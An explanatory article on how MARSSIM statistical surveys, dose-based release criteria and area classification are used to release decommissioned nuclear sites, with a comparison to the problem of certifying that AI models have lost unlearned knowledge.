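# Statistical surveys for releasing decommissioned nuclear sites, and what they offer for certifying that AI models have lost knowledge

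## What it means to release a nuclear site, and why the question is asked of AI models

Decommissioning is the last stage in the life of a nuclear facility. The owner shuts down the plant or laboratory, removes the fuel and radioactive equipment, cleans or demolishes the buildings, and asks the regulator to end the license. In the United States, the regulator is usually the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or, for many users of radioactive materials, a state that licenses them under an agreement with the NRC. The owner must show that the radioactivity remaining on the site is below a set limit. Owners usually do this by following the Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM), which the NRC wrote with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Department of Defense.

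Nuclear sites include much more than power reactors, the best-known examples. In the opening chapter of an earlier edition, EPA and its partners put the number of places that have handled radioactive materials in the thousands, from weapons plants covering hundreds of square kilometers to the nuclear medicine departments of small hospitals.

### Why nobody can show zero

Some radioactivity always remains at a decommissioned nuclear site. Each radioactive isotope decays at a fixed rate. Cobalt-60, common in reactor steel, loses half its activity every 5.3 years, while uranium-238 takes 4.5 billion years. Repeated halving never reaches zero, and cleaning can't remove everything either. A crew can scrub a floor or plane off its top centimeter, but contamination gets into cracks, drains and the soil under the slab, and each further pass removes less and costs more. What remains is called residual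 radioactivity, which is radioactive material that past licensed activity has left at a site, in addition to natural background.

Site surveys use three kinds of unit. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and measures the amount of radioactive material. A detector registers counts per minute, which are always fewer than the decays because much of the radiation travels in other directions or stops before reaching the sensor. A sievert, or in American usage a rem (100 rem to the sievert), measures dose, the energy that radiation deposits in the body, weighted for the harm it does. Site limits are small enough that regulators state them in thousandths of a rem, or millirem. Counts can be converted to becquerels with a calibration, but converting becquerels to millirem is much less certain because it requires a model of how people will live on the land.

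Every reading at a site also includes radiation that the owner did not cause. Soil and brick contain uranium, thorium and potassium-40, cosmic rays reach the ground, and the weapons tests of the 1950s and 1960s spread a thin layer of cesium-137 over the northern hemisphere. Natural sources give the average American about 310 millirem a year.

A survey cannot show that a site has no residual radioactivity, because clean ground also gives off radiation. Suppose a detector registers an average of 50 counts a minute on clean ground. Decay is random, so one-minute readings vary by roughly the square root of that number, about 7 counts, which hides residual radioactivity that adds only one count a minute. Counting for longer helps, but to separate 51 from 50 by three standard errors, a surveyor needs some 15 hours at the suspect spot and another 15 on clean ground. For half a count, she needs 60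 hours at each. However long she counts, some smaller excess would still go undetected. Clean ground also differs from one field to the next, often by more than a count a minute, and counting longer at one spot does not remove that difference.

Regulators therefore set a limit above background. This limit, called the release criterion, is the dose or risk limit that a site must meet before it leaves regulatory control (25 millirem a year for most NRC licensees seeking unrestricted release). When the NRC proposed an overhaul of its radiation rules in July 2026, it considered a threshold below which radiation would count as categorically safe, and decided that current evidence does not support one. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency kept the linear model, in which every added dose carries some added risk. Setting a release criterion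 therefore means deciding how much added risk to accept, and a survey can only test whether the site meets that criterion.

### What changes when the license ends

Once the NRC terminates a license for unrestricted use, the site is no longer legally a nuclear site. NRC inspections and fees end, nobody has to fence or monitor the land, and the owner can sell it for houses or a farm with no radiological condition on the deed. The NRC can also release a site for restricted use, in which case limits on what people may do there stay in force and the owner must set money aside to pay for maintaining them.

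Termination is close to final. Under the NRC's License Termination Rule of 1997, the agency will require more cleanup afterwards only if new information shows that the site did not meet the criteria and that the remaining radioactivity could pose a significant threat to public health and safety. By then people may have built on the land. DOE regulates most of its own sites, so much of its land has no NRC license to terminate, but DOE shows comparable evidence under its own orders before it gives up control.

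### The sequence of surveys

EPA's draft *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2020), which the agencies released for public comment, presents the steps in order. A worked example in the appendices to EPA's final *MARSSIM* (2026) illustrates them. It concerns a "Specialty Source Manufacturing Company", which from 1978 to 1993 mixed radioactive liquids into a plastic binder, let the mixture harden, and sealed it in metal holders for use in classrooms, instrument calibration and consumer products.

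Once a site has been identified, investigators begin with the historical site assessment. They go through licenses, old survey results and accident records, interview former staff, walk the grounds, and work out which radioactive materials might be where. At the example company, the assessment shows that the plant used many radionuclides (radioactive forms of elements), but only cobalt-60 had a half-life longer than 60 days. The radioactivity of a substance with a 60-day half-life falls about 70-fold in a year and 300,000-fold in three, so a survey team that arrives a few years after shutdown can concentrate on cobalt-60.

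The scoping survey is a first, limited round of measurements, which surveyors place by judgment where the records suggest contamination is likely. They use it to check whether the site's recorded history is roughly right and which areas need more attention. A characterization survey follows wherever there is something to clean up. The team maps how far and how deep the contamination goes, for instance by drilling cores out of concrete, and the owner uses the results to plan the cleanup. The same data show how much readings vary from place to place, which later determines how many samples the final survey needs.

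During cleanup, crews take quick readings to decide whether to keep scraping or stop. MARSSIM calls these remedial action support surveys. They guide the work but do not by themselves justify releasing the site.

The final status survey is done after cleanup to show that the site meets the release criterion. Surveyors divide the site into bounded areas. In each area, they typically combine a moving scan with samples or measurements at fixed points, compare the results with the limit, and make one decision for the whole area. The regulator then reviews the survey report and may send its own staff or a contractor to measure part of the site again.

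MARSSIM concentrates on the final status survey of building surfaces and surface soil. Deep soil and groundwater need other methods, and a companion manual, MARSAME, covers materials and equipment. The final result still depends heavily on the earlier steps. If the historical assessment missed a radionuclide, the final survey may not test for it, and a clear statistical result for cobalt-60 would not reveal the omission.

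### Four statistical terms

Surveyors measure a small part of a site and decide about all of it, so some of their decisions will be wrong. They may release a site that is still too contaminated, or refuse to release one that is clean enough. MARSSIM treats these two mistakes separately, using the standard terms of hypothesis testing.

A car buyer refuses to drive on brake pads thinner than 3 millimeters. She has a cheap gauge that reads a bit high or a bit low each time. She presumes that the pads are too thin unless her readings convincingly show otherwise. This presumption is the null hypothesis. If she rejects it when it is true, she makes a Type I error and buys a car with worn brakes. If she keeps it when it is false, she makes a Type II error and walks away from a sound car. Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. In this example,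 it could be the chance that she buys the car when the pads are 6 millimeters thick.

A test's power depends on the stated alternative, which here is a pad thickness. If her rule passes 5 of every 100 cars whose pads are exactly 3 millimeters thick, its Type I error rate is 5 percent. The same rule might pass 20 in 100 at 3.5 millimeters, a power of 20 percent, and 95 in 100 at 6 millimeters, a power of 95 percent, so calling it "a powerful test" means little without naming the thickness. A power curve plots the chance of passing against the true thickness, and the final MARSSIM has an appendix on calculating such curves for sites. If she takes more readings per car, she can raise the power at 3.5 millimeters without passing more worn brakes.

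She could instead have presumed that the pads are fine until the gauge shows otherwise. Buying a car with worn brakes would then be the Type II error. MARSSIM allows either presumption. In Scenario A, surveyors presume that the area exceeds the limit until the data show otherwise, and in Scenario B they presume the opposite.

### The manual and its revisions

Before MARSSIM, NRC licensees worked from a 1974 regulatory guide with a table of acceptable surface contamination levels, and later from a 1992 draft manual on surveys for license termination. Robert Meck of the NRC and Anthony Wolbarst of EPA had the idea for an interagency working group, and the NRC and its three partners published MARSSIM's first edition in December 1997. Revision 1 is dated August 2000. The agencies announced it in the Federal Register that October and issued a list of corrections in June 2001. Surveyors used Revision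 1 for about 25 years.

The agencies agreed in 2010 that the manual needed a thorough revision. Their draft is dated May 2020, but they did not open it for public comment until June 16, 2021, with a notice in the Federal Register. They later reopened the comment period, which ended in February 2022. The NRC at one point expected to issue the final version in fiscal 2025, but it came out in July 2026. The cover of the second volume, however, is dated March 2026. The NRC's page for the manual (2026) gives July 2026 for both the finished manuscript and publication, and EPA's page on *MARSSIM* lists the official notice under July 30.

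EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM) Revision 2 Factsheet* (2021) sets out the changes the agencies planned to make. It describes the draft, so it needs checking against the final version, whose appendices confirm most of it.

| Change announced in 2021 | The agencies' reason | In the final appendices |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement quality objectives, including uncertainty | To comply with current national and international guidance on measurement | An appendix on how precision affects the planning and performing of surveys |
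| Scan-only surveys | To keep up with detector technology | An appendix on site-specific scanning where the radionuclide also occurs in background |
| Scenario B | To cover criteria such as "indistinguishable from background" | A table of decision errors and worked power curves for Scenario B |
| Fuller treatment of small areas of high activity | To make the requirements clearer to survey designers | Tables of the risk of missing such an area, by its size and shape |
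| More contact with the regulator during survey design | Feedback from regulators who use the manual | Advice in the worked example to settle expectations with the agency early |
| Updated information on instruments | To keep up with detector technology | Tables of equipment, including large mobile detector arrays |
| Ranked set sampling for radionuclides that are hard to detect | To give flexibility in specific cases | No appendix on the subject |

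Ranked set sampling reduces laboratory work by having the team rank several candidate spots using a cheap field reading, then send samples from only the chosen spots for costly analysis. The 2021 list also included plainer wording on the gray region (the range of concentrations in which planners accept larger error rates), terms that match the companion manuals, and guidance for uranium mill sites.

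In one announced change, the agencies chose to state that MARSSIM, the country's best-known release method, is the wrong method for discrete radioactive particles. These are tiny, intensely radioactive specks, such as fragments of fuel or activated metal. An average over a large area gives little information about them, and a soil sample will almost always miss them. The EPA Science Advisory Board, which reviewed the draft, called the caution useful but judged that the manual's content on particle sites "is inadequate and fails to address many important considerations". NRC slides on the revision list the subject among the main public comments, along with requests for guidance on subsurface surveys, on validating scans, and on when Scenario B applies. NRC staff have since written separate interim guidance on particles. Under it, licensees should make reasonable efforts to ensure that no remaining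 particle could push a dose over the limit.

MARSSIM is also guidance, not law. According to a footnote in the final text, "should" marks a recommendation, and the agencies do not intend surveyors to apply every recommendation literally at every site. The release criterion, set in regulations or an agency's orders, is binding, but the owner and the regulator settle in the survey plan how the owner will show compliance.

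### A developer's claim that a model has forgotten

An AI developer may claim that a model no longer holds certain knowledge, a claim much like the site owner's. A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. What the model learns from its training text is spread through those numbers, and it can include steps toward making a pathogen more dangerous, or the medical details of a private person who wants them removed. Deleting documents from the training set does not change a model that has already learned from them. The developer may therefore try unlearning, which means changing the trained model to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge of a chosen subject, usually through further training or a direct edit to the weights.

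An auditor, who might work for a regulator, a customer or the developer itself, has to decide whether to believe this. She can question the model and get refusals or wrong answers, but a model that lacks the knowledge and one that merely fails to produce it can answer in the same way. She is worried about residual knowledge, which is targeted knowledge that remains in an unlearned model, whether or not ordinary questions bring it out. To judge how much is too much, she also needs a comparison. Researchers commonly use a retrained reference model, which is trained in the same way but without the targeted data. For a large model, that costs about as much as the original training, so she often won't have one. She must still judge from a finite number of tests whether the knowledge has gone, how sure she is, and which kind of mistake she would rather make.

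## Evidence from records and dose models: the limit and the classes of area

The release criterion is a dose to a person, and no instrument can measure the dose that someone will receive on the site years from now. Before the final status survey, the owner therefore uses a model to convert the criterion into a concentration, which surveyors can measure. The owner also uses the site's records to decide how closely to examine each area.

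### The criterion in the regulations

Section 20.1402 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the criterion for unrestricted release for most NRC licensees. eCFR's *Radiological criteria for unrestricted use* gives the text in force on July 9, 2026. Residual radioactivity distinguishable from background may give the average member of the "critical group" no more than 25 millirem (0.25 millisievert) a year, including any dose from drinking groundwater. The owner must also have reduced the radioactivity to levels that are "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

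The critical group is the people reasonably expected to receive the greatest exposure, such as a family that builds a house on the land and eats from its garden. The limit applies to the group's average member, so a child in that family with unusual habits could receive more. The dose is the sum of what the body receives from outside during the year and what material swallowed or inhaled in that year will deliver over the following 50 years. Owners must calculate the highest annual dose in the first 1,000 years after decommissioning.

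ALARA requires an owner who is already under 25 millirem to consider further cleanup and to weigh the harm it would do. The regulation gives deaths in transport accidents as an example. Trucks carrying soil to a distant disposal site sometimes crash, and at low enough concentrations of radioactivity, hauling the soil away endangers more people than leaving it in place.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would also remove ALARA from all its regulations, on the grounds that it invites subjective and inconsistent enforcement. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh compared ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit to also drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, according to WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that companies would lose an incentive to keep up practices that protect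 workers and the public. The proposal leaves existing dose limits unchanged, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). Comments closed on August 31, and the rule could take effect early in 2027.

The NRC's new text for section 20.1402 would change site release less than the headlines suggest. It keeps the 25 millirem limit and still requires the owner to reduce radioactivity to "levels where further reductions would not be justified", given harms such as traffic accidents. The text drops the term ALARA, but owners would still have to consider reductions below the limit, and the new wording seems to leave about as much to judgment as the old.

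If the NRC releases a site with restrictions on its use, the dose must also stay under 100 millirem a year should those restrictions fail. The limit rises to 500 where more cleanup is technically impossible, prohibitively expensive or harmful on balance, if the owner funds checks of the restrictions at least every five years. The proposed rule keeps both limits.

### From a dose to a concentration

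To convert the 25-millirem dose limit into a concentration, analysts first define an exposure scenario, which describes a person and how they live. For open land, the person is traditionally a resident farmer who lives in a house on the site, drinks from a well there, and eats vegetables, meat and milk raised on the soil. For a building, it is usually someone who works inside.

The analysts then list the pathways by which radiation or radioactive material reaches this person. Gamma rays reach the farmer directly from the ground. The farmer also breathes in dust, swallows a little soil, and takes in whatever has moved from the soil into crops, animals and well water. A computer code calculates the annual dose through each pathway per unit of concentration in the soil. The best-known code is RESRAD (for "residual radioactivity"), which Argonne National Laboratory developed for DOE. The NRC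 has a simpler program, DandD, with cautious default settings, and has published the results as screening values that owners of uncomplicated sites can use instead of doing their own modeling.

The limit for a radionuclide is then a single division:

wide-area limit = permitted annual dose ÷ (sum over all pathways of annual dose per unit concentration)

MARSSIM calls this limit the derived concentration guideline level, or DCGLW. It applies to the average across a survey unit, one of the areas that surveyors divide the site into based on its history. Small patches may exceed it, up to a higher limit that depends on their size.

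Cobalt-60 is a simple example because almost all of its dose comes from one pathway, gamma rays from the ground. Someone who stood day and night on deep, evenly contaminated soil would receive about 0.44 millirem a year for each becquerel per kilogram. Under RESRAD's default settings, the resident spends half the year's hours indoors, where the house lets through 70 percent of the gamma rays, and a quarter outdoors on the site. The resident therefore receives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25, or 60 percent, of the full dose, which is 0.264 millirem a year for each becquerel per kilogram. Dividing 25 millirem a year by 0.264 gives a limit of about 95 becquerels per kilogram.

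Now suppose that the land becomes an office park. The worker is there for 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, all of them indoors. The effective exposure drops to 16 percent, and the limit rises to about 355 becquerels per kilogram. The soil is the same and so is the permitted dose, but the office park may keep nearly four times as much cobalt. (Both figures ignore the minor pathways and the cobalt's decay during the year.)

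The worked example in the final MARSSIM, about the company that made small radioactive sources, uses a limit of 140 becquerels per kilogram for cobalt-60 in soil and 8,300 becquerels per square meter on the surfaces of structures. EPA marks both as illustrations that owners should not apply generally. The soil figure equals the NRC's screening value. The surface figure converts to 5,000 decays a minute per 100 square centimeters, the average that the NRC's 1974 guide allowed for most beta and gamma emitters. That guide came long before the 25-millirem criterion.

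One conversion remains, from becquerels to what the instrument displays. The surveyors at the example company used a counter with a window of 126 square centimeters, which registered 30 percent of the decays beneath it. At the limit, it would show

(5,000 decays per minute ÷ 100 cm²) × 126 cm² × 0.30 = 1,890 counts per minute,

which the example rounds to 1,900. Clean concrete gave about 283 counts a minute on the same counter, so a floor exactly at the limit would read a little under 2,200. For soil, the laboratory counted 100-gram portions, and a portion at the limit contains 14 becquerels.

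The 30 percent efficiency figure matters as much as any part of the dose model. Cobalt-60 emits low-energy beta particles, and paint or a film of water absorbs some of them. If the true efficiency on a painted wall were 20 percent, the wall could hold 50 percent more cobalt than the limit allows while the counter still showed 1,900.

### Sites with more than one radionuclide

The limits for single radionuclides each use up the whole 25 millirem. A site that sat just under the limit for cobalt-60 and just under the limit for cesium-137 would give its resident nearly 50. Surveyors avoid this with the unity rule, under which the fractions must add up to no more than one:

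C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … ≤ 1

Here C is the average concentration of each radionuclide and L is its wide-area limit. Suppose the limits are 140 becquerels per kilogram for cobalt-60 and 410, the NRC's screening value, for cesium-137. A field that averages 100 of cobalt and 160 of cesium is well below both limits, but the sum is 100/140 + 160/410, or 0.71 + 0.39 = 1.10. The field fails because the resident would receive about 27.6 millirem a year. If the owner removes enough soil to lower the cobalt to 80, the sum falls to 0.96 and the field passes at about 24 millirem.

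The rule is conservative when the doses from different radionuclides peak in different years. Cobalt-60 delivers most of its dose in the first decade, while uranium may take centuries to reach a well. Adding their fractions combines two peak doses that no one will receive in the same year.

Some radionuclides are expensive to measure. Strontium-90 emits no gamma rays, so a laboratory has to separate it chemically from each soil sample. MARSSIM lets surveyors measure an easier radionuclide in its place if the two occur in a steady ratio. Suppose that early samples show one becquerel of strontium for every ten of cesium-137, and that the strontium limit is 63 becquerels per kilogram, again the NRC's screening value. The surveyors then measure only cesium, against a lower limit that leaves room for the strontium they expect:

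1 ÷ (1/410 + 0.1/63) = 248 becquerels of cesium per kilogram

This saves a lot of laboratory work, but it depends on the ratio being right. Strontium usually moves through wet soil faster than cesium, so the ratio near an old drain may differ from the ratio in the yard. If the true ratio in some corner were three to ten, soil that just met the adjusted limit would have a sum of 1.79 and give about 45 millirem a year, yet the cesium readings would look normal. Surveyors can find the error only by sending samples from that corner for the full analysis. In practice, their reason to choose that corner comes from the records or from someone who remembers the drain.

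### Why EPA and the NRC disagree about the limit

EPA also cleans up radioactive sites, under the Superfund law of 1980, but it starts from cancer risk rather than dose. For any substance that causes cancer, Superfund cleanups aim to keep an individual's added lifetime risk between one in a million and one in 10,000. When the NRC adopted its 25-millirem criterion in 1997, EPA objected that the resulting risk was too high.

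Both agencies use a linear model, in which risk is proportional to dose. A resident who receives 25 millirem a year for 30 years accumulates 0.75 rem. The NRC estimates five fatal cancers per 10,000 people for each rem, so this dose adds a fatal cancer risk of about 4 in 10,000. EPA, which also counts nonfatal cancers, put the risk at about 5 in 10,000. It argued for a limit of 15 millirem a year, or a risk of about 3 in 10,000, which it treated as close enough to the top of its risk range. In 2014 it lowered that limit to 12 millirem. EPA also wanted contaminated groundwater to meet the drinking-water standards, whatever the total dose.

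EPA's main reason was consistency. It saw no justification for accepting more cancers from a former reactor than from a former solvent dump. It wanted the separate groundwater limit because an aquifer can supply people who live far from the site and aren't covered by the farmer scenario.

The NRC replied that 25 millirem is a quarter of the 100 it allows a member of the public to receive from a licensed operation, which leaves room for exposure from other sources. It added that ALARA would bring doses at most sites below 25 anyway. It thought lowering the limit from 25 to 15 would cost owners a lot and prevent very few cancers, and that a separate groundwater limit was unnecessary because the 25 millirem already includes the dose from drinking water.

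The two agencies' dose limits were closer than their argument suggests. They differed by a factor of 1.7, while the choice between a house and an office in the cobalt example changed the permitted concentration by a factor of almost four. The disagreement over groundwater was more substantial, because a site can keep the total dose from all pathways within 25 millirem and still have a well that violates a drinking-water standard.

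EPA could in principle order more cleanup on land that the NRC had already released, which was a risk for owners. In October 2002 the agencies signed a memorandum of understanding that reduced this risk without changing either agency's limit. EPA agreed to keep leaving NRC-licensed sites to the NRC in most cases. The NRC agreed to consult EPA if groundwater would exceed the drinking-water standards, if it planned to release a site with restrictions or under alternate criteria, or if soil concentrations would exceed the values in an attached table.

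The table also shows how much the level that triggers consultation depends on how the land will be used. For cesium-137, consultation begins at about 220 becquerels per kilogram for residential land and 410 for industrial land. For strontium-90, the two values are about 850 and 40,000. Cesium mainly irradiates people from the ground, which affects both workers and residents, but strontium reaches people through food, and workers on an industrial site don't eat food grown there.

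EPA's values are not always stricter than the NRC's screening values. EPA's residential value for cesium is about half the NRC's 410, but its residential value for strontium is 13 times the NRC's 63. Most of the strontium gap probably comes from the NRC's assumption that the resident farms the land, so an assumption about diet has more effect here than the agencies' dispute over acceptable risk.

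Some states have set lower limits. Maine's legislature, for example, required the owner of the Maine Yankee reactor to stay under 10 millirem a year, with no more than 4 from groundwater.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety guides that many countries follow. Its 2006 guide on site release recommends that a released site give people in the critical group no more than 0.3 millisievert (30 millirem) a year above background. The owner should reduce the dose further where reasonable, but need not once it is under about 0.01 millisievert (1 millirem) a year. If a site's restrictions fail, the dose should stay under 1 millisievert (100 millirem) a year. The NRC's figures are close to these, except that it allows 500 millirem in difficult cases.

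### Sorting a site by its history

A survey team can't examine hundreds of hectares as closely as a laboratory floor, so it relies on the historical site assessment to choose which areas to examine most closely. According to EPA's *MARSSIM* (2000), the assessment also shows how likely contamination is to have moved, and may supply data for the dose model. Its most important result is an initial division of the site into impacted and non-impacted areas.

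An area is non-impacted if there is no reasonable possibility that it contains residual radioactivity, and surveyors leave it out of the final status survey. All other areas are impacted, and surveyors sort them into three classes as evidence comes in. The survey unit sizes below come from EPA's *What sizes does MARSSIM recommend for survey units?*, and the scan coverage comes from the first revision of MARSSIM.

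| Area | What the evidence indicates | Suggested survey unit, structures | Suggested survey unit, land | Share of surface to scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | Before cleanup, concentrations above the wide-area limit, known or likely | Up to 100 m² | Up to 2,000 m² | All of it |
| Class 2 | Some residual radioactivity, but not above the limit | 100 to 1,000 m² | 2,000 to 10,000 m² | 10 to 100 percent |
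| Class 3 | None, or a small fraction of the limit | No maximum | No maximum | Spots chosen by judgment |
| Non-impacted | No reasonable possibility of any | None | None | None |

The agencies do not require these sizes. They keep Class 1 units small because surveyors make one decision per unit from an average, and in a very large unit, clean ground could bring the average down enough to mask a contaminated corner. The size should also match the dose model. If the model assumes a family living on half an acre (about 2,000 square meters), an average over 20 acres is a poor guide to contamination on the half acre where they might build. But small units are costly to survey. Some contaminated sites in New Jersey cover more than 200 acres, and each would need about 400 Class 1 units.

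MARSSIM treats an impacted area as Class 1 unless the owner can justify a lower class. Cleaning the area does not lower its class, because cleanup often misses some of the contamination.

EPA's worked example applies this to the source company. Workers handled open radioactive liquids in a high hall, 20 meters by 20, at the north end of the building. The planners put the hall's floor and the lowest two meters of its walls in Class 1, divided into four units of 140 square meters each. They put the upper walls and the ceiling in Class 2, along with 60 square meters of paving outside the roll-up door, where trucks came and went.

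The offices were harder to classify. The planners made them Class 3, along with the lawn and the rest of the paving, so that they would get at least a few measurements. One could argue for calling the offices non-impacted, since the license did not allow radioactive materials there and neither the operating records nor earlier surveys pointed to any. But people who work in a contaminated hall can carry contamination to their desks, and the measurements took little effort.

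The 140-square-meter units are above the suggested size. The planners accepted the larger size because their scanning instruments could detect cobalt-60 at concentrations below the wide-area limit, so they were unlikely to miss a hot patch between the fixed measurement points. They could depart from the table because they could give the regulator a written reason.

### When the history is wrong

The final survey can reveal that an area was put in the wrong class, because surveyors expect different readings in each class. They expect no reading above the wide-area limit in a Class 2 area, and none above a small fraction of that limit in a Class 3 area. Before the survey begins, they set investigation levels at about those points. When a reading exceeds the level for its area, they return to the spot, measure again, and look for a cause.

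Suppose that a soil sample from the example company's lawn contained 120 becquerels of cobalt-60 per kilogram. That is below the limit of 140, and the lawn might easily pass the statistical test, but the result contradicts the owner's claim that the lawn held almost no contamination. The surveyors might find that someone used to rinse equipment outside the back door. They would then separate that part of the lawn, move it to Class 1 or 2, and survey it again with the smaller units and fuller scanning that its new class requires. They would also have to ask what else the records left out, because if the history was wrong about the lawn, the case for the other Class 3 areas is weaker.

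This safeguard works worst in the areas where the owner has made the strongest claims. The statistical test determines the number of samples in a survey unit, and that number does not grow with the unit's area, so a lawn of several hectares may get no more samples than a single room. If a spill covered 1 percent of a Class 3 lawn and surveyors took 14 samples at random points, the chance of at least one landing on the spill would be 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or 13 percent. A full scan, as in Class 1 areas, would probably find a strong spill, but a judgmental scan would find it only if someone already suspected the right place.

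Surveyors take no measurements on non-impacted land during the final survey, so the decision to release it depends entirely on the records and on whatever the regulator chooses to check independently. Since 1988 the NRC has required licensees to keep a file of spills and other events that matter for decommissioning. Before then, a plant could bury waste behind a fence or wash down a loading dock without leaving any record for an investigator to find 40 years later. Interviews with former employees fill some of the gaps, if they are alive and willing to talk, and old aerial photographs can reveal a trench that no document mentions.

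The exposure scenario has no comparable check. Under NRC guidance, owners may base it on land uses that are reasonably foreseeable over roughly the next century, and should also consider less likely but plausible uses. This is more realistic than assuming a farmer on every site, and it usually gives a higher limit. But a survey in 2026 can show only how much cobalt or strontium is in the ground, not whether someone will sink a well there in 2090, or dig a basement and spread the deep soil over a garden. If the owner assumed the site would be used for offices and someone later grows vegetables there, the dose could exceed 25 millirem even if every measurement in the survey report was correct.

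## Evidence from random samples: testing a site presumed contaminated

By this stage the owner has a limit for each radionuclide and a map of survey units, both based on records and models. Surveyors must then determine whether each unit meets the limit, often from only 10 to 30 measurements per unit. The top 15 centimeters of soil in a 2,000-square-meter unit weigh about 450 metric tons, and 29 one-kilogram samples are less than 0.01 percent of that. Another 29 samples from the same ground would give a slightly different average. The design of the survey determines how often such chance differences lead surveyors to release a unit that exceeds the limit, and how often to reject one that meets it.

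### Presuming that the unit fails

In Scenario A, surveyors presume that the unit exceeds the limit, and the owner has to overturn that presumption with data. If X is the concentration of residual radioactivity in the unit, the two hypotheses are:

null hypothesis: X > wide-area limit

alternative hypothesis: X ≤ wide-area limit

Rejecting the null hypothesis means releasing the unit. A Type I error is therefore releasing a unit that is still too contaminated, and a Type II error is holding back one that is clean enough. Planners set the probabilities of these errors, α and β respectively, before the survey begins. In MARSSIM's worked example, they chose 5 percent for each in the Class 1 units of the source company's manufacturing hall.

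In the appendices to its final manual, EPA advises planners to ask which mistake would do more harm, and to choose the null hypothesis so that only clear evidence can lead them to make it. EPA calls this approach "guilty until proven innocent", in contrast to a jury trial.

A unit exactly at the limit has at most a chance α of passing, and a more contaminated unit has a smaller chance. Whether 5 percent is low enough depends on how much harm a unit slightly above the limit would do. Under the linear model of radiation risk, a unit 10 percent over the limit poses 10 percent more risk than one exactly at it. EPA concludes that planners can sometimes accept a fairly high α at the limit, as long as the chance of release falls quickly above it. If harm instead began suddenly at some threshold, a unit just above the threshold would be far more dangerous than one just below it, and planners would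 need a much smaller α.

The 5 percent ceiling also applies to each unit separately, so the chance of an error somewhere on the site can be higher. If all 12 of the example company's interior concrete units were exactly at the limit, the chance of wrongly releasing at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Few real sites are in that position.

If the data are too few or too scattered to reject the presumption of contamination, the unit fails. This gives the owner a reason to survey well, since a clean unit is more likely to pass a good survey than a poor one. The regulator does not have to worry that the owner will get an undeserved release by saving money on samples.

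### The gray region and the relative shift

A field that averages 139 becquerels of cobalt-60 per kilogram meets a limit of 140, but no affordable survey could show that it does. Planners therefore define a gray region, a range of concentrations just below the limit in which they accept that many units will fail despite meeting the limit. The region's upper bound is the limit, and its lower bound is a cautious estimate of the unit's remaining radioactivity, usually based on earlier surveys.

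A unit at or below the lower bound should fail no more often than the β the planners chose. But a unit just under the limit fails almost as often as one exactly at the limit, which fails about 95 percent of the time if α is 5 percent. An owner who wants to avoid such failures has to clean the unit to well below the limit, even though the regulation doesn't require it.

The number of measurements depends mostly on the relative shift, which compares the width of the gray region with the scatter of the readings:

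relative shift = (wide-area limit − lower bound of the gray region) ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measurements in the unit. Suppose a cleaned field has a limit of 140 becquerels per kilogram, and earlier samples suggest it now contains about 90, with a standard deviation of 50. The relative shift is (140 − 90)/50, or 1. EPA advises planners to keep the relative shift above 1 where they can, because the number of samples needed rises steeply below 1, and notes that raising it beyond 3 saves few samples.

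An owner can increase the relative shift by removing more soil, which lowers the bottom of the gray region, or by reducing the scatter. Some of the scatter is real variation from place to place, which planners can reduce by drawing units around more uniform ground. The rest comes from the measurement method. If the field varies by 30 from place to place and the laboratory's uncertainty is 40, the total scatter is √(30² + 40²), or 50. A method with half the uncertainty would reduce the total to 36, raise the relative shift to 1.4, and cut the number of samples needed from 29 to 20.

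Whether a better method is worth its price depends on the radionuclide. Thorium-230 emits few gamma rays, all of them weak, so a quick gamma count gives a very uncertain result. A laboratory can separate the thorium chemically and count its alpha particles instead, which costs more per sample but needs fewer samples.

The weak point is that planners have to estimate σ before they have the data. If their estimate is too low, they will take too few samples, and in Scenario A that mistake harms the owner because more clean units fail.

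### The Sign test

Surveyors use the Sign test when they can measure the radionuclide itself and it is absent from clean ground, or present in amounts too small to matter. Cobalt-60 in soil is a typical case. A germanium detector identifies cobalt by the energy of its gamma rays, and natural soil contains none. The steps are as follows:

1. Subtract each measurement from the wide-area limit.
2. Discard any difference that is exactly zero, and reduce the number of measurements, N, accordingly.
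3. Count the positive differences, which come from the measurements below the limit.
4. Compare the count with the critical value for N and α. If the count is larger, reject the null hypothesis, and the unit passes the test.

The critical value is based on the case where the median concentration in the unit is exactly at the limit. Each sample is then as likely to fall below the limit as above it, like a fair coin toss. With 29 samples, 19 or more would fall below the limit 6.8 percent of the time, and 20 or more would do so 3.1 percent of the time. At an α of 5 percent, the unit therefore needs at least 20 samples below the limit to pass.

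To find the number of samples in advance, planners use

N = (Z₁₋α + Z₁₋β)² ÷ [4 × (p − 0.5)²]

The Z terms are points on the normal bell curve, and both are 1.645 when α and β are 5 percent. The letter p stands for the probability that a single measurement falls below the limit when the unit's median is at the lower bound of the gray region. For a relative shift of 1, the limit is one standard deviation above that median, and 84.1 percent of a bell curve is below that point. The calculation is then

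N = (1.645 + 1.645)² ÷ [4 × (0.841 − 0.5)²] = 10.82 ÷ 0.466 = 23.2

which planners round up to 24. They add 20 percent as a margin for lost samples and for a poor estimate of σ, and arrive at 29. With all 29, a field whose true median is 90 passes about 99 times in 100, somewhat better than the 95 they asked for.

With only 10 samples from the same field, 9 would have to be below the limit, and the field would pass only about half the time. With four samples it could never pass the formal test, because all four would fall below the limit one time in 16 even if the median were exactly at the limit, and that 6.25 percent chance is above the ceiling.

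EPA also lets surveyors skip the calculation in clear cases. If every measurement is below the limit, the unit passes, and if the mean is above it, the unit fails. The shortcut for passing is safe only when the team has taken the planned number of samples, as the case with four samples shows.

EPA's *MARSSIM, Revision 1* (2000) lists sample sizes for the Sign test that already include the extra 20 percent. A selection shows how much the sample size depends on the relative shift and the error rates.

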